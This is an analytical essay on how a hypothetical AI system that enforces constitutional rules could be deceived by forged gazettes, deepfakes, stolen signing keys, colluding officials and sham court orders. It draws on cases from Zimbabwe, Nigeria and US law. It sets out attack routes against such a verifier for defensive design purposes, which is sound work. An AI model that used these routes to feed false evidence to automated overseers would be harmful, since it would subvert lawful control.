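# Forged records, deepfakes and corrupted data feeds as attacks on AI systems that verify official acts

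## What an AI enforcer would have to verify

An AI enforcer is a hypothetical AI system with the power to apply a constitutional rule, such as a limit on presidential terms, and to stop applying it once the rule has lawfully changed. It would learn of a change much as citizens do, from documents, recordings and data that other people produce and that can be faked or corrupted. A deepfake, for example, is video, audio or imagery made or altered with AI to show a real person or event falsely. A deepfake, a forged law gazette or a corrupted data feed could lead the system to conclude that a parliament had voted when it had not, and so to stop applying a rule that was still law. Suspicion of fakery could also lead it to ignore a real vote.

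No one appears to have built an enforcer of this kind, so the evidence on how one would fare is indirect. It comes from tests of AI models and from courts, registries, news agencies and prediction markets, where people already have to decide whether an official act took place. An official act here means a vote, signature, order or ratification that changes the law.

### The proposal

The idea of an AI enforcer belongs to writing about the very long-term future. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a given human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years. Such goals could include keeping future decisions democratic and enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.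 Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that these institutions are feasible but say little about whether anyone will build them. They grant that nobody yet knows how to give an AGI the intended goals reliably, though they suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem.

They argue that digital error correction, which in its simplest form means keeping many copies and going with the majority, makes accidental damage to a stored goal extremely unlikely, and that copies on several continents protect it from earthquakes. Applying the goal to new situations is harder, so the institution would keep one or more AI minds that understand the goal in detail. When a case was unclear, the institution would start a fresh copy, whose values would have had no time to drift, describe the case and ask for a judgment.

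The philosopher William MacAskill restated the plan for constitutions in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his version, a dominant power or a single country trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working systems still have the same goal. MacAskill compares the reloading to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

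Madison's ghost could explain what the amendment clause was for, but somebody would have to tell it whether Congress had passed an amendment last week. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognize a version of this problem. A judge may need to learn many facts, and different summaries of a complicated situation may lead to different judgments. They propose starting many copies of the judge, giving each a different summary and letting them compare their conclusions. That should work well against random error and quirks in the order of the arguments. It does much less when every summary relies on the same false source, such as a forged gazette, because even faithful copies will then agree on the wrong conclusion.

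An institution that never let its rules change would avoid the problem, but the same three writers count insufficiently flexible values among the dangers of stable institutions. They find it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything "except for a few endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting. Once a constitution has an amendment clause, its term limit in effect means "two terms, unless the amendment procedure has taken place". Whether the procedure has taken place is a question about events, which can't be settled by storing the text carefully.

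*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that run buildings, defines a constitution partly as a set of rules that take a more demanding procedure to amend than ordinary rules and are enforced by machinery separate from the agents. That machinery is a digital twin, a computer model of the building. According to the paper, a constitution with a "fallible verifier inherits that fallibility", and the causes include sensor drift and calibration error. An enforcer of term limits would rely on gazettes and parliamentary databases instead of sensors, and some people have strong reasons to tamper with those records.

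More modest proposals also depend on facts. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government should refuse illegal orders, and they expect future agents to be able to track relevant changes to the law. Similarly, Anthropic already wants its model Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's own request. It says so in what it calls Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the model's values and has no legal force over a state; the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the passage. Whether a president's third term is legitimate may depend on whether an amendment passed, so a refusal on those grounds would also rest on evidence about a vote.

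### One Sunday's evidence

Suppose a constitution limits a president to two terms. Parliament can change the limit if 200 of its 300 members support the change in a recorded vote and the amendment is then published in the gazette, the official journal of new laws. Near the end of the president's second term, the enforcer receives a PDF of the gazette with an amendment allowing a third term, a video of the parliamentary session, and a data record showing 214 votes in favor. If all three are accurate, the two-term limit no longer applies and the enforcer must stop enforcing it.

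The country in this example is invented, but its numbers are ordinary. Bulawayo24 reported that in June 2026 Zimbabwe's National Assembly voted 216 to 42 to pass a bill lengthening presidential terms, which needed 187 votes. *Democracy undermined by a manufactured opposition*, an opinion piece in NewsDay, dates the vote to June 18.

The path from the members' votes to the enforcer's decision has five steps: act, record, publication, transmission and interpretation. The act is the vote itself. It may never have happened, and news of a vote on a Sunday is unusual. It may also have had 190 members in favor, been cast by people who were not members, or been on a different text from the one in the PDF. Later steps cannot repair a defect in the vote, but they can easily hide it.

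Next, a clerk enters the tally and a camera films the chamber. These records can be wrong without any attacker. In July 2017 Zimbabwe's National Assembly held a somewhat chaotic vote on an earlier amendment about the appointment of senior judges. The official Votes and Proceedings showed the bill falling short of two-thirds. Parliament replied that the document did not reflect the actual vote and that it had since corrected the error, according to the Zimbabwean legal monitoring group Veritas on the website Kubatana. Two members, Innocent Gonese and Jessie Majome, went to court and alleged that there had been no proper vote. In *Innocent Gonese and Jessie Majome vs Parliament of Zimbabwe*, available from Law Portal, the Constitutional Court decided on a balance of probabilities whether any voting took place and whether the ayes reached 180. It held that the challengers had failed to disprove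 either.

An enforcer that relied on the original record would have rejected a vote that the court let stand. But one that accepted every correction would let anyone who can correct the minutes amend the constitution. The court also put the burden of proof on the people who denied the vote. That is a natural choice for a court, which can summon witnesses and take its time, but a riskier one for a machine that is likely to be given forged records.

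Publication turns the result into a public notice. Somebody may slip a false notice into a real gazette, or change a clause between the vote and the printing. Officials may also publish in good faith an amendment that never met the conditions. The 2017 bill then received 53 votes in the Senate. Parliament accepted 53 as enough, President Mugabe assented, and the amendment appeared in the gazette on September 7, 2017. In March 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that it had needed 54. A machine that treated the gazette as conclusive would have been wrong for two and a half years, even though nobody had forged the notice.

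The notice probably reaches the enforcer through a feed, a channel that a machine reads automatically, such as a gazette website or a parliament's data interface. During transmission, an attacker might alter the file, imitate the website, or hold back a later notice that cancels the first.

The enforcer would still have to interpret the law, deciding what legal effect the evidence has if it is true. In the Senate case, nobody disputed the vote count. The question was whether the required two-thirds meant two-thirds of the 79 filled seats, which takes 53 votes, or of all 80 seats, which takes 54. Veritas had argued for 54 right after the vote, so the answer was foreseeable, but the nine judges who confirmed it did so more than two years after hearing the arguments. They suspended their declaration of invalidity for 180 days so that the Senate could vote again, and in February 2021 a smaller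 bench added 90 days. By then, as the Constitutional Court of Zimbabwe's *Judgment No. CCZ 2/23* (2023) recounts, the parliament that passed the bill had dissolved for the 2018 election. One of the three judges on the smaller bench would have refused the extension because, in that judge's view, granting it would condone a breach of the constitution's rule that pending bills lapse at dissolution. An enforcer that could record the law only as amended or not amended would have been unable to record its status correctly for much of this period.

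The 2026 amendment is even closer to the invented example. President Mnangagwa signed it on July 7. Xinhua's *Zimbabwean president signs constitutional amendment bill into law* (2026) reports that it extends the presidential term from five years to seven and moves the end of his current tenure to 2030. The gazette published it, but Veritas' *Constitution Watch 8/2026* (2026) gave the opinion that the act was not in force, because an extension that benefits incumbents needs a national referendum and none had been held. An enforcer could confirm that every file was genuine and still be unable to determine how long the president may stay in office. It also could not look up a ruling, because Zimbabwe's courts, according to Bulawayo24, had turned away attempts to stop the bill while it was in parliament.

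O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an AI system should decide such questions. A system that relies on its own legal reasoning might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could unsettle the legal order. They find it more appealing to have the system predict what a court would decide, but some rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to reach a court, and the prediction must ignore facts such as whether a judge takes bribes. The answer can also depend on the model. In an example from Lawfare, ChatGPT interpreted a constitutional clause about soldiers and private homes by its literal wording, while Claude interpreted it by its purpose. Neither answer was plainly wrong, according to Lawfare.

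### What software can check in a file

Ordinary security technology is most useful at the transmission step. It rests on a few basic ideas.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file. Its length is fixed, however long the file is; the widely used function SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing 214 to 215 in the gazette PDF gives a hash that looks unrelated. Designers of hash functions try to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. So if the enforcer already has the right hash from a source it has reason to trust, it can check whether it received the right PDF. If the hash came from the same web page as the PDF, an attacker who replaced the PDF could have replaced the hash too.

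A digital signature removes that weakness. The gazette office has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. To sign the PDF, the office's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the file. As long as the private key has stayed secret and nobody has broken the underlying mathematics, the check succeeds only if the office signed that exact file.

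The enforcer still needs to know that the public key belongs to the gazette office and not to an impostor who made their own pair of keys. A certificate is a statement of who owns a key, signed by an organization called a certificate authority. A higher authority may vouch for the first one, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the enforcer's builders chose in advance to trust.

If a thief copies the gazette office's private key, the certificate authority can revoke the office's certificate by announcing that nobody should rely on it any longer. The announcement protects only those who receive it. If the theft and the revocation both happen on Saturday, but the enforcer last fetched the list of revoked certificates on Friday, it will still accept the thief's signature on Sunday.

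When all these checks succeed, the enforcer has good grounds to treat the PDF as authentic, meaning that the gazette office issued it and nobody has changed it since. These checks do not establish whether the office was authorized to publish it or whether 214 is an accurate count. The same is true of a video with content credentials, which are a signed statement of where a media file came from.

### Who might be attacking

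An outsider without access, such as a partisan group abroad with a good video generator, can produce a convincing PDF and a convincing video of a session, but it cannot sign as the gazette office. An enforcer that requires valid signatures will stop most of what such a group can do. The group's best chance is to forge evidence that the enforcer accepts unsigned, most likely the video.

Signatures offer little protection against an insider with credentials, such as the clerk who enters the votes or the administrator who posts the gazette. A false notice from that administrator carries the office's real signature and passes every signature check. A mismatch with the records of other steps may expose it, for example if the gazette shows an amendment with 214 votes but parliament has no record of a session.

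A government may run the gazette, the parliamentary database, the state broadcaster and even the certificate authority, and it can order all of them to publish the same false result, leaving no mismatch between them to detect. It can also stage a parliamentary session. For term limits, this is the most worrying attacker, because the sitting president has the most to gain from a false amendment.

The design of an AI enforcer affects how hard people will try to deceive it. In MacAskill's version, the military and police robots take instructions from the constitutional AGI, so deceiving that one system redirects all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly worry that if a single district judge could change how every law-following AI interprets a statute, that judge would come under enormous pressure. They suggest a randomly chosen panel of judges instead. An official who alone held the gazette's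 signing key would face much the same pressure, because that official would control which facts the AIs accept.

### Two ways to be wrong

False acceptance occurs when the enforcer accepts an official act that never happened. For example, it might accept a faked amendment and let the president run for a third term that the constitution still forbids. False rejection occurs when it rejects an act that did happen. In that case, 214 elected members might lawfully change their constitution, only for a machine to keep enforcing the old one. With the same evidence, stricter checks reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. Requiring the speaker of parliament to confirm every amendment in person would stop many forgeries, but it would also block a genuine amendment while the speaker was in the hospital.

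Elementary decision theory gives a threshold for accepting the amendment. Let *p* be the probability that the amendment is genuine, *a* the harm from a false acceptance and *r* the harm from a false rejection. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *a* from accepting and *p* × *r* from rejecting, so accepting is better when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *r*). If a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection, the enforcer should be more than 90% confident before it stops enforcing the limit. If the two are equally harmful, it should be more than 50% confident. The system's designer has to choose the ratio of *a* to *r*, and people who disagree about the president will probably disagree about that ratio.

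Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a cautious institution in a dilemma could choose an option that is suboptimal but not catastrophic. That option is hard to identify here. An enforcer that took the seemingly cautious course of keeping the old limit whenever the evidence was imperfect would make the constitution unamendable in practice, defeating the purpose of its amendment clause.

Even a small risk of accepting a forgery grows with repeated attempts. If each forgery has a 1% chance of success and attackers make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts would not be independent, because attackers learn from failure and the institution can learn from the mistakes it notices. Still, an institution meant to last for millions of years will face far more than 100 attempts, and one success may be enough, since a false amendment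 can also rewrite the amendment clause. A majority whose genuine decision is wrongly rejected can often return with better evidence, but not always in time. If candidates must register by Friday, an enforcer that needs another week to be sure will keep the president off the ballot.

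## Authentic, authorized and accurate records

A record is a document, recording or database entry that reports an official act. It is authentic if the body or person it names as its source issued it and nobody has altered it since. It is authorized if whoever issued it had the legal power to do so and meant to. It is accurate if it correctly states what happened. A record can have any one of these properties without the other two.

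Suppose a junior clerk in the invented parliament takes a bribe and issues a notice, under the clerk's own name, that the term-limit amendment has passed. The notice is authentic because the clerk wrote it, but it is neither authorized nor accurate, because the clerk had no power to announce results and there was no vote. Now suppose that, while the speaker is abroad, the deputy speaker, who has full power to certify results, misreads a count of 190 as 214 and issues the certificate in the speaker's name. The certificate is authorized, but it is not authentic, because the speaker didn't issue it, and it is not accurate, because the count is wrong. Many medieval forgeries were accurate but neither authentic nor authorized. Monks sometimes forged a royal charter for land that a king really had given their monastery, because the original was lost or had never existed.

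### What scholars of forgery look for

Diplomatics is the study of whether documents are genuine, and one of its founding works is Lorenzo Valla's 1440 attack on the Donation of Constantine. In this decree, the emperor Constantine supposedly gave Pope Sylvester I authority over Rome and the western empire in the fourth century. Valla, an Italian scholar who worked for a king who was quarreling with the pope, showed that the decree's Latin was wrong for the period. For instance, it refers to officials in Rome as satraps, a Persian title that made no sense there. Historians now usually date the forgery to the eighth century.

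Valla is famous for his argument about language, but he had others. He objected to the donation's authorization, arguing that Constantine had no right to give away half the empire and Sylvester had no right to accept it. He also objected to its accuracy, pointing out that there was no trace of Sylvester ever ruling, such as officials or coins. That objection would have been sound even if the document had come from Constantine's own office. A modern forger with a language model is unlikely to use an anachronistic word like "satrap", so these less famous arguments may be more useful to an enforcer.

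The archival scholar Luciana Duranti adapted diplomatics to modern records in a series of articles that began in 1989. Duranti distinguishes three kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic if a public authority guarantees it, diplomatically authentic if it follows the practice of its time and place and carries the signature of a person competent to create it, and historically authentic if the events it reports took place. A certificate in perfect official form with false contents is legally and diplomatically authentic but not historically authentic. In later work on electronic records, Duranti treats a record's reliability as dependent on how it was made, including how closely the issuing office controlled the procedure. Protecting the record afterwards preserves its original reliability but can't increase it.

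Nigeria's budget law for 2026 may be a certificate of this kind. It allocated about 1.3 billion naira to a presidential council for promoting foreign intervention. In preliminary findings reported in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), a House of Representatives committee said in September 2026 that no law or presidential order had ever created the council. Anyone who checked the budget to see whether the council existed would have found it listed there.

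### Nigeria's tax acts

A more serious discrepancy had already emerged in Nigeria, in four 2025 acts that replaced much of the country's tax law. The House passed the bills in March and the Senate in May, according to 21st Century Chronicle's *Reps set up panel to probe discrepancies in gazetted tax laws*. The chambers agreed on a "harmonised" text, and President Bola Tinubu signed the bills on June 26. The official gazette bears the same date, but the president's office did not announce publication of the main act until September 6, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nigeria Gazettes Tax Act, 2025* (2025).

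Professional readers noticed early that the text of the law had changed. In *Updates on the Nigeria Tax Act 2025* (2025), published in July, the accounting firm KPMG told clients that the gazette of the main act differed from the harmonised text behind its earlier newsletter, and described the differences as refinements in the signed version. That was a natural reading, since tax advisers use the gazette to settle doubts about a law's wording.

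According to African Business' *Tampering allegations dog Nigeria's new tax laws*, an opposition member, Abdulsamad Dasuki, told the House on December 17, "What was passed on this floor is not what is gazetted." ICIR's *Few days to implementation, Reps raise alarm over alterations* reports that he had spent three days comparing the gazetted acts with the harmonised text and with the House's official journal, the Votes and Proceedings.

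The worst discrepancies were in the Nigeria Tax Administration Act. The House had let tax authorities investigate suspected violations. The gazetted clause, which Trust Radio's *Tax laws altered?* prints next to the original, also let them have suspects arrested. Another new clause required taxpayers to deposit 20% of the disputed amount before they could appeal from the tax tribunal to the High Court. A section-by-section comparison in The Guardian Nigeria's *Tax law controversy deepens as National Assembly releases CTCs* found that the gazetted act setting up the new revenue service left out parliament's power to summon the agency's head. Random copying errors would be unlikely to favor the tax collector this often, but no one has established who made the changes or why.

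The government denied altering anything. *Gazette furore* (Umoru, Erunke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the information minister, Mohammed Idris, admitted he had not seen the two versions but said there was only one as far as the government was concerned. Taiwo Oyedele, who chaired the president's tax reform committee, said nobody could establish a discrepancy without the bills certified by parliament's clerk, and that even the committee had no copy of them. He also said the deposit clause was in a draft gazette but not the final one.

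The same newspaper article describes a report attributed to the House committee investigating the matter, but the report was almost certainly not the committee's. It was already circulating on December 22, and according to Peoples Daily's *House adhoc committee moves to wrap up probe into alleged discrepancies*, the committee first met on December 23. Oyedele complained in Leadership that the report had been written before the committee met. Yet like the monks' charters, it contained true claims, correctly listing the arrest power and the deposit among the clauses that parliament had never approved.

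Parliament's leaders ordered a new printing of the acts on December 26, according to Nairametrics' *National Assembly orders review, re-gazetting of Nigeria tax laws* (2025). NALTF's *National Assembly Orders Re-Gazetting of Tax Reform Acts* reports that an internal review had confirmed significant discrepancies. Emmason's *Court Okays Implementation Of New Tax Laws From January 1* reports that Tinubu refused on December 30 to delay the reform and that a court in Abuja dismissed a suit to stop it. The laws took effect on January 1, 2026. Two days later, the House released certified true copies of the acts, which contained neither the arrest power nor the deposit.

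For a few days, even officials were unsure which text was the law. The head of the revenue service said on January 5 that the agency had to enforce the gazetted laws, not parliament's versions, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. The next day, the agency's website had two download buttons for the Tax Administration Act, which led to gazettes with the same date and number but different contents. BusinessDay reported this from a letter by a man named Doherty, who had tried both buttons.

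The mastheads would not have helped Doherty much. An early print of the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Nigeria Tax Administration Act, 2025* (2025) and what appears to be the January reprint are both No. 117 of volume 112, dated June 26, 2025, with the same government notice number. One visible difference is the price of an overseas subscription, 37,500 naira in one and 110,500 in the other. This suggests that the two were printed at different times, but it doesn't indicate which text parliament passed.

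Suppose Nigeria had signed every gazette with a key that nobody could steal. An enforcer that downloaded the act in the autumn of 2025 would have verified the signature, correctly concluded that the gazette was authentic, and accepted an arrest power that parliament had never granted. In January it would have held two authentic gazettes with the same number. A reliable timestamp could have shown which was newer, but always trusting the newest version is dangerous because a fraudulent correction would also be newer than the original.

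Dasuki found the problem by comparing the gazette with records from earlier in the process, and having been present for the vote no doubt helped. A machine could make the same comparison in seconds if it had the earlier records, but the public did not get the certified copies until January. Those copies were also not fully independent of the gazette, because the clerk's office that certifies bills also starts the gazetting process (Okoye, 2026, *NASS to clarify alleged discrepancies on gazetted tax acts*). Parliament's main reform was to tell the government printer to accept gazetting requests only from the clerk or the clerk's representative. That closes other routes into the gazette but makes the clerk's office a more valuable target.

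### What the inquiries found

The opposition's own committee concluded in January 2026 that the gazetted laws had been illegally altered and that at least three versions of the Tax Administration Act were in circulation, according to *Reps minority caucus confirms alterations in gazetted tax laws* (Twaki, 2026). The House replied that a party caucus has no power to set up a parliamentary committee. Its spokesman called the issue "institutionally resolved" but also said the official committee was still working, according to Arise News' *Altered Gazetted Tax Law Tears House Apart*. Members of that committee had told a newspaper that they expected to finish before parliament returned on January 27, according to TheNigeriaLawyer's *We are still finalising our work*.

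Oyedele, by then a junior finance minister, gave the most revealing account at a lawyers' conference in April. Trust Radio's *Tax Reform* prints the remarks in full. Oyedele had watched more than 30 hours of parliamentary video to work out what members had agreed. One threshold for small businesses was 100 million naira in the agreed text but 50 million in what Oyedele called "the false version of the Gazette". After Oyedele's team complained, a second version corrected about 90% of the problems it had identified. Three months had passed by then, and waiting for a perfect text would have used up the transition period, so the government went ahead. If this account is right, people released the official text knowing it still contained errors, though for an understandable reason.

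Within days Oyedele's committee said that reports of an admission of errors were misleading and that the legislative inquiry had "long been concluded", according to TheNigeriaLawyer. But the official committee does not appear to have published any findings. The speaker dissolved all of the House's temporary committees with effect from August 28 (Agbo, 2026, *Reps dissolve Ad Hoc committees with immediate effect*), and they had to hand their working papers to the clerk (NALTF, *Speaker Abbas Dissolves All Ad Hoc Committees Over Failure To Meet Deadlines*). In September Oyedele, now finance minister, set up another group to review the acts for ambiguities and unintended consequences, according to allAfrica.

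Two lawsuits from February 2026 addressed the issue more directly. The legal news post *JUST IN* describes one, which asked Nigeria's Federal High Court whether the president signed, the gazette printed and the government now enforces the same text that parliament passed. *Group drags FG to ECOWAS Court over alleged tax law alteration* (Jannamike, 2026) reports on the other, which went to the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS.

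### Which record a court believes

Courts in the United States have disagreed for well over a century about what to do when records of the same law conflict. The federal answer comes from the Supreme Court's 1892 decision in *Field v. Clark*. Importers, including the Chicago merchant Marshall Field, objected to paying duties under the Tariff Act of 1890. They argued that the act was not the bill Congress had passed, because congressional records indicated that both chambers had passed a section on tobacco taxes that was missing from the final act.

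Once both chambers have passed a bill, a clerk prepares a final copy, called the enrolled bill, which the presiding officers of the two chambers sign and send to the president. The Court refused to look beyond this copy. Under what is called the enrolled-bill rule, it held that the officers' signatures, followed by the president's, are conclusive proof that Congress passed that text. The Court gave two main reasons: judges owe respect to an equal branch of government, and the law would become dangerously uncertain if anyone could challenge a statute by finding a mistake in a legislative journal. The Court also considered the objection that the presiding officers might sign a bill that had never passed. It replied that this would take a deliberate conspiracy, which judges should not presume.

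The Supreme Court later took the same approach to constitutional amendments. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), opponents of women's suffrage argued that Tennessee and West Virginia had broken their own legislative rules when they ratified the Nineteenth Amendment. The Court held that the states' official notices were conclusive for the secretary of state, and his proclamation for the courts. An enforcer that adopted this rule would lift a term limit on the word of one official, who had relied on the word of others.

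Many American states have at some time followed the journal-entry rule instead, which lets a court strike down an act if the legislature's own journal shows that it was not passed properly. The journal is useful evidence because it is closer to the vote, and members who were present can object if it is wrong. But journals also contain mistakes. Zimbabwe's parliament said that its official journal was wrong about the 2017 vote.

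### Thirteen months or thirty-six

The US Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 is a good test of both rules because hardly anyone disputed the facts. In December 2005 the Senate passed a version that had Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, pay rent on certain medical equipment for 13 months. A Senate clerk preparing the text for the House wrote 36 months by mistake. The House passed that text by 216 votes to 214 on February 1, 2006. A clerk then changed the number back to 13 in the enrolled bill, the presiding officers signed it, and President George W. Bush signed it on February 8. The difference between the two rental periods was worth about $2 billion over five years.

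The US Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same bill, but they had passed different versions. The consumer group Public Citizen sued because the act also raised the fee for filing a federal civil case from $250 to $350. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington applied the enrolled-bill rule from *Field v. Clark* and treated the signed copy as conclusive proof that both chambers had passed the act, so it is valid law with the number 13 in it.

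The journal-entry rule could have led to the opposite result, but only if the journals were detailed enough. An entry that the House had agreed to "the Senate amendment" would have looked regular. To find the error, a court would have needed the full text each chamber voted on. Oyedele made a similar point about Nigeria in April, asking why the process did not require parliament to number and publish the text at every stage.

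Under the enrolled-bill rule, an enforcer would have only one document to check, which the presiding officers could sign digitally, and it could reach a decision at once. Nobody could unsettle a genuine amendment years later by finding a mistake in the minutes. The rule would even have helped in Nigeria, provided the enforcer had the text that Tinubu signed, because that text and not the gazette would have been conclusive. But the rule also makes the presiding officers the people to bribe, threaten or replace. An enforcer of term limits has to worry mainly about a conspiracy between a president and the leaders of the legislature, which the Court declined to presume in 1892. Respect for an equal branch also doesn't carry over easily to a machine that people would build because they were unwilling to take that branch's word for everything.

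An enforcer that followed the journal-entry rule would be harder to fool with a false amendment, since an attacker would need to corrupt the journal as well as the signed copy. But a real amendment would be easier to block, because an opponent who could not stop 214 members from voting might still be able to alter the minutes afterwards. False entries in official databases do occur. A court that finds a conflict between journal and statute can hear the clerk testify. The enforcer would need some equivalent, or it would have to reject any amendment whose records conflict.

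In *D & W Auto Supply v. Department of Revenue* (1980), Kentucky's highest court abandoned the enrolled-bill rule, partly because modern record-keeping had made legislative records more dependable than they were in the nineteenth century. Kentucky courts now presume that a signed bill is valid, but a challenger can overcome the presumption with clear, satisfactory and convincing evidence from other records. This seems the best starting point for an enforcer, because it lets the machine give the signed copy great weight without ignoring strong evidence against it. The designers would still have to decide how strong that evidence must be, which again means trading false acceptances against false rejections. They would also have to decide who may present it, since a machine that reopened the question for every complaint would never settle it.

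### Who meant to sign

All of these rules assume that a signature expresses a decision, an assumption at issue in the dispute over former US president Joe Biden's autopen. Autopens are machines that reproduce a person's signature with a real pen, and American presidents have used them for decades. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to affix the signature, for example by autopen, but may not delegate the decision to sign. In 2011 Barack Obama had a bill extending parts of the Patriot Act signed by autopen while he was in France.

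Biden's staff used an autopen for many acts of clemency near the end of his term. In March 2025 his successor, Donald Trump, declared some of the pardons void, alleging that Biden had known nothing about them, and in June ordered an investigation. Biden replied that he had made the decisions himself. The two men disputed the last part of the definition of "authorized", whether the person with the power meant to use it. There was no serious doubt that the documents came from the White House or that the president has the power to pardon.

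Biden's account to The New York Times in July 2025 shows how hard it can be to establish what an official authorized. For large groups of prisoners, he had approved the criteria for clemency but not each name. When new information from the prison authorities led to small changes in a list, aides ran the final version through the autopen without going back to him. It is reasonable to say that Biden meant to free everyone who met his criteria, but less clear that he meant to free a particular person whose name was added after he last saw the list. For the pardons on his final evening in office, the records included an email from the account of his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, approving the use of the autopen. The email is useful evidence, but it records the president's decision at second hand.

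In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee argued that actions signed by autopen should be considered void if there was no contemporaneous record of Biden's approval. Democrats answered that the committee's own witnesses had said that Biden made the decisions. In late November Trump announced that he was canceling every document Biden had signed by autopen. By the end of 2025 no court had set aside any of Biden's pardons on this ground.

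The committee's standard would be convenient for a machine, but it is stricter than the law clearly requires. In *Rosemond v. Hudgins* (2024), a federal appeals court said that the Constitution does not require clemency to be in writing. The prisoner in that case, James Rosemond, claimed that Trump had commuted his sentence in a phone call in December 2020. The judges examined accounts of the call and concluded that Trump had expressed support for releasing him but had not commuted his sentence. So a valid pardon may leave no document for an enforcer to verify, and a president may sincerely express support for a pardon without granting it.

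A constitution written with an enforcer in mind could avoid much of this by making the act include a record of the decision. It could require, for example, that the president approve the final list of names before two witnesses, and treat a pardon without that record as void. The rule would need to be in place beforehand, because after a change of government, an enforcer that asked the White House whether a pardon was authorized would be asking a president who hadn't made the decision.

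## Forged documents and what a signature on them proves

The gazettes and pardons in those disputes came from the offices named on them, but many forgers have no connection to any such office. They make a document at home and send it to an organization that acts on such documents, often one that receives thousands and has little time for each. An enforcer would be open to the same attack if it accepted a copy of an amendment, or of a court ruling about one, from anyone who sent it.

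### Court orders sent to Google

Google often hides a web page from its search results when someone sends it a court order finding the page libelous, even if the order does not require Google to do anything. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2021), in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, studied how people abuse this policy. He collected the orders from American libel cases that people had sent to Google and that had reached Lumen, a database of takedown requests, between 2012 and mid-October 2016. Lumen held about eleven million notices, according to Harvard Law School. Volokh then searched for the courts' own files by case number.

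He found about 700 orders that seemed legitimate and more than 200 that were forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious. He gives the counts in the article's introduction, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*.

| What was apparently wrong | Number | Would the court's docket reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| No court had issued the order | over 90 | Yes |
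| The defendant did not exist | over 30 | No |
| A real defendant falsely admitted writing the page | over 30 | No |
| The plaintiff hardly tried to find the defendant | about 60 | Perhaps, to a careful reader |
| The order also covered official documents or news articles that the defendant had not written | about 10 | No |

The first number includes a few forgeries from after October 2016. Harvard's article includes the bad orders in the 700, but Volokh's introduction treats them as additional, so they make up a little over a fifth of the total. An enforcer might see a much higher share, because real constitutional amendments are rare (the United States has adopted 27 since 1789) and anyone can send in a fake one every day.

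In 2016 Google received what looked like a judgment from Miami-Dade County, Florida, against a reporter named Celia Ampel for libeling a company called MergeworthRX. The case number belonged to a different case, and MergeworthRX had never sued Ampel. Google acted on the forgery, though Volokh thinks it checks most orders against court records and ignores most of the forged ones.

Checking the court's docket exposes a forged judgment however good the forgery looks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nevada Lawyer Accused of Complicity in Forging a Court Order* describes a disciplinary complaint about a judgment sent to Google in February 2020. The court's stamp had the same date and time as the one on an earlier filing, and included a stray line from that filing's paper. It was also dated two days before the judge had supposedly signed. The lawyer denied knowing that the document was forged and blamed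 a former employee. A more careful forger would have avoided these mistakes, but the docket would still have contained no such judgment.

Checking an order against the docket fails when the forger deceives the court instead of Google. In the cases with invented defendants, someone, perhaps a reputation management company, appears to have filed a real lawsuit and then sent the court a confession in the defendant's name. Judges will generally accept an agreed settlement and close the case. The resulting order is authentic and authorized, so it matches the docket when Google looks it up, but its central finding is false.

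Something similar could happen to an enforcer that consulted court records to settle doubts about an amendment. Allies of the president could sue a supposed opponent of the amendment, who would admit in court that the vote had been regular. If the judge accepted the admission, the enforcer would find a real court ruling. It should therefore give less weight to a ruling when nobody with an interest in the opposite result took part in the case. Volokh similarly advises website owners to try to contact the author of the page, besides checking the docket, because the author is most likely to know if the lawsuit was a sham.

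Checking an order against the docket also requires that the docket be open. Courts seal or destroy some files, including many about expunged criminal convictions. An outsider with a copy of an order from such a file can learn only that the file is closed. Volokh proposes that courts let anyone with a copy confirm that it matches the original. A court could publish a hash of each sealed order, which would reveal little about the contents. A constitution that allows secret emergency decrees would need something similar before an enforcer could recognize them.

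### Requests from real police accounts

American police normally need a warrant or subpoena to obtain a customer's data from a phone or internet company. When someone's life is in danger, police can instead send an emergency data request, which no judge reviews. In November 2024, Krebs on Security (2024) reported an FBI warning that criminals were sending fake emergency requests from hacked police and government email accounts. According to Schneier on Security's *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests*, one request claimed that a person would "suffer greatly or die" if the company did not comply.

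Companies usually comply with police demands for customer records. Verizon received more than 127,000 demands from law enforcement in the second half of 2023, including over 36,000 emergency requests, and supplied records in about 90% of cases. 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Her Data to a Stalker* reported that the company had also given a customer's address and phone logs to a stalker posing as a police officer, who then drove to an address with a knife. The digital rights group EFF points out that the impersonation was poor. The stalker named an officer who did not exist, left out a form that the state requires, and wrote from a Proton Mail address, which anyone can get. A program with a staff list and a checklist would have caught all three defects, but it would have been less likely to catch a request sent from a real officer's hacked account.

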